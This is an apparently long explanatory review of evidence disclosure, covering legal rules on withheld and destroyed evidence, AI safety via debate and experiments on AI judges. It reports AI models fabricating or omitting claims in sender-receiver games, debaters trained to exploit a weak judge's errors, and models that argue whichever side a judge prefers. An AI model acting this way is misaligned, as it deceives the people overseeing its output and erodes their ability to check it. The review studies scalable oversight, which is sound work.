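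Mahmud and colleagues also replayed the games with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. When they removed all checks and made claims free, Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more. When they instead showed the receiver the true value of every attribute that Grok mentioned, fabrication almost disappeared and Grok left out unfavourable attributes, as the deterrence condition would suggest. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under these rules and least accurate without checks, so removing lies helped the receiver more than the extra omissions hurt it.

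### A playbook from past games

Because the receivers differed mainly in how they used their checks, Mahmud and colleagues tried to improve how Grok used its own. They found the highest-scoring receiver in each game and kept the games in which the sender had also done well, since those senders were harder to resist. They then calculated how often these winning receivers checked the sender's claims about each attribute, and how much they spent in total. Instead of retraining Grok, they put these figures in its instructions, with a spending limit 25% above the winners' average.

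The playbook raised Grok's score as a receiver by 0.8% in the smaller games and 6.5% in the larger ones. The cost of its checks fell by 3% and 19% respectively, and its accuracy did not fall. The improvement therefore came from avoiding wasteful checks, not from detecting more lies.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the playbook on only one receiver, Grok, and reused messages that the senders had already written. In practice, senders could adapt to the playbook. If it tells the receiver to check an attribute only rarely, q falls for that attribute, and a sender that knows this can lie about it more safely. An assessor could make some of its checks at random to keep q above zero for every checkable claim. All five models also date from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist.

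### Questions from the other side

Checking a submitted document can confirm that it is genuine but not that there are no others. A lawyer who suspects a witness is holding something back can question the witness in court. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, work out what cross-examination adds when parties can withhold evidence but not fake it.

In the main example, a plaintiff and a defendant are equally likely to be in the right. Every dispute has one document that favours the right side 70% of the time, and half of disputes also have a second document that shows conclusively which side is right. Each party decides how hard to search, and finds either all the evidence or none. The plaintiff has the burden of proof. A plaintiff who finds a favourable first document and an unfavourable second one shows only the first, and wins unless the defendant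 has found the second.

Suppose the defendant's lawyer can question the plaintiff about whether there was a second document. Some honest plaintiffs will seem evasive and fail, and some dishonest ones will pass. The lawyer chooses the questions and wants the plaintiff to fail as often as possible. But if the questions are so harsh that nearly everyone fails, the arbitrator will ignore the result. The lawyer's best choice is therefore the harshest questioning whose result the arbitrator will still act on.

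Out of 1,000 plaintiffs who have found the evidence, 302 show only the favourable first document and get no reply. Of these, 250 have nothing else and 52 are hiding the second document. Because the first document can be misleading, only 175 of the 302 deserve to win, and without questioning the arbitrator would get the other 127 wrong. With the lawyer's best questions, 154 plaintiffs fail, half of whom deserve to win. Ruling against all 154 corrects 77 errors and creates 77 new ones, so the total is still 127. The lawyer gets the whole benefit of the information, as the prosecutor does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example.

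The result is worse when questioning leads both parties to search less. Questioning the plaintiff is a substitute for finding the second document, so defendants search less. Plaintiffs search less because the evidence they find is less likely to win the case. The table shows the effects for two sets of possible questions. In the second, it is easier to make someone look dishonest than to clear them.

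| | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Dishonest plaintiffs who fail | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| First set, opponent only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| First set, both lawyers | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |
| Second set, opponent only | 76% | 13% | 65% | 99% | 71.7% |
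| Second set, both lawyers | 83% | 38% | 19% | 65% | 76.0% |

Questioning by both lawyers works better because the plaintiff's own lawyer can follow up. If a witness has failed on a minor inconsistency, a further question may clear it up. The opposing lawyer expects this and avoids attacks that a follow-up question would defeat. With the first set of questions, only 36 of every 1,000 plaintiffs who have found the evidence now fail, and 28 of those 36 deserve to lose. Fluet and Lanzi recommend that a procedure allow both kinds of questioning or neither.

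With the second set, even questioning by both lawyers leaves the arbitrator slightly worse off than no questioning. The arbitrator learns a little more from each plaintiff who has found the evidence, but fewer plaintiffs find it.

An assessor that asks its own questions benefits as much as it would from two lawyers, provided it can ask the same things. It could also let each party propose questions and then choose the most useful ones, as some people have suggested for university hearings on sexual assault. However, the model assumes that the person being questioned answers truthfully. If Laura can tell an AI assessor anything she likes, most of her answers will be soft claims. Questions help more when they produce an answer that can be checked, such as the name of the shop where Laura bought the meat.

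### Duties to disclose

The law can also counter omission directly by requiring a party to hand over evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) does this for people harmed by defective products, including software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible and asks for evidence, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. Defendants can also demand evidence from claimants if they show that they need it to answer the claim.

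If a defendant fails to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the burden of proof on that point moves from the claimant to the defendant. This is milder than the extreme skepticism in the unraveling argument, because a defendant with other good evidence can still rebut the presumption and win. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, in particular because the product is technically complex.

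The law firm CMS expects that the presumption may tempt manufacturers to disclose huge volumes of documents. A manufacturer can comply by sending everything, but a claimant who receives 100,000 pages may be no better off than one who receives nothing. To address this, the directive lets a court order a party to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form. But if the manufacturer prepares that version, it is again selecting and wording the evidence.

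The deterrence condition also applies to a disclosure duty. Here the gain is what the party gets by hiding a document, and q is the chance that the court discovers the document exists. That chance is fairly high for a routine record such as an inspector's report, but it may be close to zero for an internal email that nobody outside the company knows about.

### Needing the evidence to ask for the evidence

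Most duties to disclose begin with a request, which the person making it has to justify. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, describes how this can defeat people who challenge AI and other automated systems. To show that they need access to a system, claimants have to know how it works, which they can't find out without access. Many such cases are dismissed or settled before a court considers their substance.

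Two American criminal cases involved TrueAllele, a program that estimates how well a DNA sample matches a suspect. In one, the California case *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, the defendant asked for the program's source code. The court refused, partly because published articles and patents already explained the method and the defence's own expert had shown she understood it. But many different programs can fit the same description of a method, and an error may exist in only one of them.

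In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court granted access to the same program. The defence got past the obstacle because it could point to an existing review of FST, a different program based on a similar method. The reviewers had examined FST's source code and found an undocumented step, which later work showed overstated the likelihood of guilt. The court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven validation studies supporting the program.

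Access to evidence is not always enough to check it. In the *New York Times* lawsuit over AI training data, OpenAI gave the news publishers two virtual machines on which to search for their articles. After the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The publishers blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the publishers had used the machines. The court later appears to have settled on having OpenAI search its data for web addresses and six-word sequences that the publishers supply, although this can miss paraphrases. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the publishers have since asked the judge to sanction OpenAI. They allege that it deleted ChatGPT conversation logs and concealed for two years that it already had tools for finding their content. If OpenAI did conceal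 the tools, the publishers could not have known to ask for them.

Cen and colleagues count seven things that the company usually has and the claimant lacks: the model, the data, the documentation, the usage logs, expertise, computing power and software infrastructure. They propose a three-step test for deciding on a request. In the first step, the court refuses if the claimant could already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has. In the second, it compares two ratios and allows the request if

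benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimal access ÷ risk of minimal access

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is the company's expected financial loss from granting access. Minimal access is the least that would let the claimant reproduce the harm. In the third step, the company can either offer an alternative that serves the same purpose, such as supervised testing, or keep its secrets and accept an adverse inference.

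The second step depends on figures that the parties have reasons to distort. Only the company knows what its trade secrets are worth, so its estimate of the risk is close to a soft claim. The first step is also difficult, since the court has to judge what unseen evidence could prove. Drawing an adverse inference avoids some of these problems, because the assessor needs to know how likely the company is to have the logs, not what they contain or what they are worth. That likelihood is often easy to establish for a system in commercial use.

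### Evidence that no longer exists

A party can avoid a request for a document by destroying it first. American courts can respond by telling the jury that it may assume the lost evidence was unfavourable to that party. In *Hoffer v. Tellone*, decided in February 2025, Hoffer had sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, for excessive force, and a video of an officer using a taser on him was missing. The trial judge refused to give the jury this "adverse inference" instruction. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that, for lost electronic evidence, Rule 37(e)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows the instruction only if the judge or jury finds it more likely than not that the party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information.

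Some courts used to apply a lower standard. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Clarifies Spoliation Law in Hoffer v. Tellone* cites the earlier view that negligence was enough, because each party should bear the risk of its own negligence. A 2015 rule change ended this for electronic information, and courts must now find intent before they give an adverse inference instruction, presume that the evidence was unfavourable, or dismiss the case. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, notes that the change did not affect the law on physical evidence. A court may therefore treat the loss of a paper file more harshly than the loss of a recording.

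An assessor that weighs evidence in odds would not draw such a sharp line. Suppose a police department accidentally loses 20% of its videos, whatever they show, and deliberately deletes a quarter of the remaining ones that would hurt it. Harmful videos then go missing 40% of the time and harmless ones 20% of the time, so the loss of a video doubles the odds that it was harmful. But if half of all videos are harmful, only a third of the missing ones were deliberately deleted. On these figures alone, a court would not find intent and would give the jury no instruction. Always presuming that a missing video was harmful would be wrong a third of the time. The assessor can instead double the odds that the video was harmful.

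If evidence is lost for reasons unrelated to what it contained, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds shouldn't change. This is often true of routine deletion. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, another case that Cen and colleagues discuss, officers processed visa applications using spreadsheets that the immigration authorities deleted every day. The rejected applicant couldn't examine them, but the authorities had not singled out that applicant's record.

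Companies that use AI can arrange for such records never to exist. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI systems did and what people told them to do. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the memo creates no new legal duties. But the memo specifically mentions zero data retention, in which the provider of an AI model does not store prompts and outputs.

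A company that chose this arrangement before any dispute arose could not have known which outputs would hurt it, so the absence of logs is weak evidence of what they would have contained. An assessor can still put the burden of proof on the company, on the older principle that a party should bear the risk of its own negligence. Otherwise, a company could escape adverse inferences by keeping no records.

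## AI debate as a contest over evidence

An AI system can produce a proof or a computer program that no human has time to check line by line. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to supervise such systems. A second, equally capable AI system looks for errors in the first one's answer, and a weaker judge decides between them. The debaters are interested parties, because each gains only by winning, and the judge is an assessor who knows much less than they do.

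### How the game works

Both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one who said the most useful true things. One debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal is mainly a training method. If honest debaters win, systems trained on many such games should become honest. After training, people can ask for an answer without a debate.

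Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt certain after each of these statements, so the debate should end only when one side has no reply left. The debaters never mention beaches or prices, because they follow only the line of argument that decides the answer. A debate can therefore be short even if the full list of considerations is very long.

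This depends on the claim that, in such a game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat that claim as something to test for each kind of question and judge. They also point out two differences from a courtroom. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so both can give the same answer. A debater can also win by refuting just one statement, which a judge may find hard to accept if the opponent's other statements were convincing.

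### Choosing which pixels to show

The first experiment was a disclosure game in the strict sense, because the debaters could choose which evidence to show but couldn't alter it. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels, and made it the judge. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

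| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar can change the story | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar names a digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

In the middle row, the liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit. In the last row, the liar must name a digit before the first pixel, and the judge compares only the two digits named. The test is still demanding because an image counts as a success only if the honest debater can beat all nine possible lies.

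The judge had learned from random pixels and didn't account for how the ones it saw were chosen. A single debater could therefore have misled it easily. An honest opponent largely made up for this weakness, as Milgrom and Roberts would predict. Naming the digit first helped so much because a liar who has said "8" can't switch to "3" when a pixel counts against 8. An assessor of disputes could borrow this rule by asking each party for a full account before showing them the other side's evidence.

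Most of the lies that succeeded were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest debater would have to show a blank spot where the 8 would have a stroke, which the rule did not allow.

A search program, not a language model, chose each debater's pixels after trying thousands of possible continuations on the judge itself, so both sides could predict exactly how the judge would react. The experiment therefore shows what nearly perfect play can achieve with evidence that nobody can fake, but it provides little information about arguments in words.

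### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues also compared debate with results about what a judge with limited computing time can verify. Alone, the judge can answer only questions that it can solve quickly. With one adviser, it can also handle a larger class called NP, which includes questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a jigsaw puzzle. If a critic may then reply, the judge can handle questions where a good answer has to survive every possible objection. Each further turn extends the range, and if longer questions get more turns, a debate between perfect players can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

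Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims 78,500. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice divides that half in the same way, and they continue until, after about 20 rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge has done about 20 additions and one primality test, instead of a million tests.

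Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. The proof assumes that the debaters can solve any problem in the class, however long it takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake. In the example, Bob can point to the wrong half only because he has counted the primes himself.

### Which conditions for full disclosure hold

Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about a contract that the judge has no time to read. A quotation is hard evidence if software has matched it to the contract, and what the debaters say about it is a soft claim. If Alice quotes a clause that promises a refund and omits the exception two pages later, Bob gains by quoting the exception.

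Some of the conditions for full disclosure are easier to meet here than in court. The judge knows what each debater wants because the game's designer decided it. One debater always gains by correcting an error. Both have read the whole contract, so the judge doesn't have to estimate p, the chance that a silent party has the evidence. A debater's silence can also turn an opponent's soft claim into good evidence. In another game that Irving and colleagues tried informally, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each can reveal one pixel to the judge. If one says that a spot is the cat's green eye and it isn't green, the other can reveal a pixel there and win. A player who doesn't has in effect admitted that the spot is green.

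Other conditions also fail in debate. A debater limited to a few pixels or 100 words has to leave evidence out. The judge may reason badly, and Irving and colleagues worry in particular that people will judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Debaters also need access to the evidence. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

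That last condition limits how much debate could help an assessor with Laura's claim. Two AI debaters could study the file and point out everything in it that favours Laura or the insurer. But neither would know what was in the freezer, and any new evidence, such as the grocery receipts, would have to come from the real parties.

The theory also requires that whoever wants the truth known can prove it. This requirement failed in the pixel game because of an arbitrary rule, but it can fail for a deeper reason in debates about difficult questions.

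### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, with human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution.

A debater may know that an opponent's argument contains a false claim but be unable to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them is so hard that a common form of encryption relies on it. One debater, Alice, falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers above 1 into ten ranges and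 says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows from the test that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which, and the rules require him to choose a range to examine. If he guesses, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again.

Alice doesn't know where the factors are either. She wins because she divided an easy question into parts that are too hard for both of them.

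An honest debater may also need an argument that is too complicated to check, so the judge can't simply rule against all such arguments. If the number really were prime, Alice could make the same ten statements, and Bob would again fail to find a flaw. The judge therefore needs a burden of proof. Researchers have since proposed several sets of rules, or protocols, that handle this differently.

### Writing out every step

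The protocol in Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a patient human could check. Bob looks for a bad step, and the judge examines only the step Bob disputes. In the large-number example, Alice would have to write out every division and could never finish.

An honest debater can then win with about as much work as it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. A person checking a contract written by an AI system might read only a few sentences, however long the contract was. The researchers also proved the result for judges whose answers vary at random, and a computer has checked that proof.

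The drawback is that the complete argument has to exist. For a large computer program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Many good arguments summarise large amounts of material that nobody will ever write out in full.

### Betting on each part of an argument

Prover-estimator debate, the method in the 2025 paper, removes this requirement. Alice divides her claim into parts, and Bob only has to say how probable each part is. Alice then picks a part and bets that Bob's figure is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until a human can judge one directly.

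Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a probability of 90%. If Alice bets that 90% is too low, she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the tenth time, so she gains nothing on average. The same is true if she bets that it is too high. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because Alice can gain on average only if she knows something that his probabilities leave out.

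This makes it harder for an honest Alice to defend a sound argument, since Bob can cast doubt on many parts of it at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be *stable*. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. An argument that fails if any one of its ten parts is false has a ρ of 10. If an argument needs the support of a majority of studies and two thirds support it, its ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

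An honest Alice can always win if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every part of it. An honest Bob can defeat false arguments, even unstable ones, on average across many questions, with computing effort comparable to Alice's. The burden of proof is on Alice, so the protocol rejects a true claim if it has no stable argument.

The 2025 version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three additional authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 revision. The corrected proof works only if each step has few parts, because the bound on Bob's effort grows about eightfold with each additional part.

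### Checking one part at random

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one part at random for further debate. He needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts, but not which of them are false.

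Suppose a claim counts as true if at least 50 of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 papers are false examples. A paper picked at random from the 66 has at least a 26% chance of being a false example, and ten independent picks have about a 95% chance of including one. If Alice instead says 50 papers support the claim, a single false example could change the answer, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets Bob object to the argument for this weakness, even if he hasn't found a false example.

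If each paper's support is also in dispute, the debate has to go down another level. With d levels, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs are enough to catch a false claim 95% of the time. With 99 parts at each level, checking everything would mean checking 970,299 items.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using a person's verdicts without any information about how the person reaches them. Cleverer rules alone therefore won't reduce the work much further on such arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that a single AI system can sometimes prove its answer efficiently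 without an opponent. According to Li and colleagues, this works, for example, when the conclusion survives errors in a small share of the human judgments.

Many legal claims have a fairly low ρ. Laura's claim might have four parts, all of which must be true: the policy covers spoiled food, the power failed, the food was in the refrigerator, and the power cut spoiled it. Its ρ is 4, so if the claim is false, a part chosen at random will be false at least a quarter of the time. All of these protocols assume that the judge can decide whether the chosen part is true, but it can't decide whether the food was in the refrigerator.

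The guarantees also cover only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine which true statements the debaters showed the judge.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed. The studies from 2023 and 2024 often used questions about a long passage that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In these studies, debate led to more correct verdicts than consultancy, both for human judges (Michael and colleagues) and for AI judges (Khan and colleagues). The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage. This suggests that the debaters helped largely by finding and quoting relevant evidence, as in a disclosure game, and less by improving the judge's reasoning.

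*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case, in which the judge sees everything. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. One model, the proposer, offered a solution and defended it. A critic then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

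The score in the table averages how well the judge identified correct solutions and how well it identified wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. The last two columns, based on a review of transcripts, show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
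|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critics in these pairings were better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tested what the critics said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking the solution. Because a better critic and a judge who tested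 its claims always occurred together, the experiment can't show which matters more. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions.

The rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. When Elasky and colleagues kept only the proposer's solution and the critic's first statement, the judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, and both could win. The benefit therefore seems to have come from a competent second opinion backed by evidence the judge could check, such as an input on which the program fails. An operator with a limited budget could pay for one good critique and skip the rest of the debate.

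### Human and AI judges compared

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave judges less to check. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers assigned the sides, so one copy always had to defend a falsehood.

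The human part of the study analysed 507 decisions by people recruited online. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a false belief about the general topic. The AI judges in the table received no such beliefs.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change |
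|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Among people who heard from a consultant, the share of correct answers fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started lower, and the two groups ended only nine points apart. With fewer than 100 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of that size. The result is good evidence that debates changed people's minds in the right direction, but weaker evidence that debates work better than consultants.

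Judgments made after a debate were more often correct when people were more confident in them. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61% of these judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. When several people's judgments were combined by a vote that gave more weight to the more confident, the share of correct answers rose from 46% before the debates to 65% after them. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

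The title's contrast between people and AI models is harder to interpret. Most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could mislead them on more questions than it could correct. To make the comparison closer, Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Among judges given a false belief, debate raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered it from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4. A model that keeps its assigned belief may be following its instructions to play a role, which is different from a person refusing to change their mind.

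When a panel of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges discussed a debate and had to agree on an answer, its accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When agreement wasn't required, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. Panels of seven judges built from different models improved from 58% to 64% accuracy after discussion. An operator who wants several AI judges should therefore use different models, or count the judges' votes without discussion if the models aren't diverse.

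Elasky and colleagues found large gains for some AI judges, while Carro and colleagues found small and inconsistent ones. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. A judge can trace a program's behaviour or test a rule on a puzzle, but it can't confirm a statement about aviation policy by reading two arguments about it. Elasky and colleagues' critic gave its own opinion, whereas half of the debaters in the other experiment defended something false. One experiment used consultancy as the baseline for debate, and the other compared the same judge before and after. Together, the results suggest that debate helps an AI judge most when the debaters know more than it does and it can test what they say.

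### Arguing against one's own view

People improved in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, which is surprising because the debaters offered only soft claims. Such claims should carry no information unless models argue less well for statements they would reject.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether arguing against its own beliefs handicaps an AI debater. They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same when the question was rephrased. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had originally given.

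This fits the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it has another possible explanation. In debates, the judge favoured the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's own views influenced the verdicts. AI models often have similar views on moral questions, so a debater defending its own view may have won because the judge already shared it. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage leads judges to the truth.

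However, when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing who had written them, it rated those that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant. An assessor who rewards polish could therefore favour the debater who doesn't believe its own case.

When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. Moving second had also helped in the pixel game. Designers can avoid this advantage by having both sides submit their statements at the same time. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's own view, the model often chose to argue for the judge's side. If both debaters are free to choose and pick the side the judge already prefers, the judge never hears the case against it.

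None of these models had trained for debate, and training could remove whatever handicap they have. Carro and colleagues (2026) review several studies of debate training. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. In another, by Kenton and colleagues, models trained through debate exploited flaws in their reward less than models trained on an AI system's ratings alone. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that if both debaters become honest, they may lose the ability to expose lies, and a debater that started lying would then win for a while.

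## How AI judges respond to skilled arguments and selected facts

A debate helps only if the judge responds to what the debaters show and not to how well they write. Suppose Laura writes to the assessor herself, while the insurer hires a law firm. If the firm finds a clause that excludes food kept in a garage, the assessor should take it into account, but it should not change its view just because the firm restates the insurer's letter in better prose.

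A judge fails this test if it never changes its mind, because it would ignore the clause, or if it sides with the better writer, because the verdict then depends on who can pay for a law firm. Better reasons and better wording are hard to separate in practice, since good lawyers find both. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how far the verdicts of AI judges depend on who argues the case.

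### Twenty judges and four advocates

Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, so there was no agreed right answer. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. For each side of each case, each model wrote five arguments of up to 300 words from the facts alone and another five with a summary of the arguments from the real case, which made 1,200 arguments in total.

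The judges were 20 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral. Most of the configurations were the same models run at different levels of reasoning. For each decision, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. Together the judges made about 24,000 decisions.

The experiment assigned advocates to sides at random. If a judge's verdicts depended only on the case, every advocate would therefore win about half the time. For two advocates who meet in n cases and win m₁ and m₂ of them, the judge's persuadability is

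|m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

The measure is the stronger advocate's win rate minus one half, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, it is 0.75 − 0.5, or 0.25.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, which means the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. In each judge's most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The formula counts any lead as persuasion, even one due to luck. With about 100 cases per pair, a judge that decided by coin toss would score about 0.04, and all 20 judges scored at least twice that.

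The table shows seven of the judges. The first two columns of figures are for advocates who had only the facts.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, average | Stronger advocate wins, most uneven pair | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
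| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 70% | 85% | 27% | 82% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

### What a low score can mean

The last two columns of the table suggest that GPT-5 nano is not the most independent judge, even though it is the least persuadable. When Suttle and Lillis presented the same two arguments in the opposite order, GPT-5 nano changed its verdict 58% of the time. Random verdicts would change about half the time.

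In another test, each judge first decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it afresh from the facts and one argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against. GPT-5 nano switched sides in 82% of these trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. GPT-5 nano seems to find almost any argument convincing, so two opposing arguments cancel out and neither advocate gains much. Gemini's score is nearly as low, but it seems to have formed a view of the case. An operator choosing a judge therefore needs all three tests.

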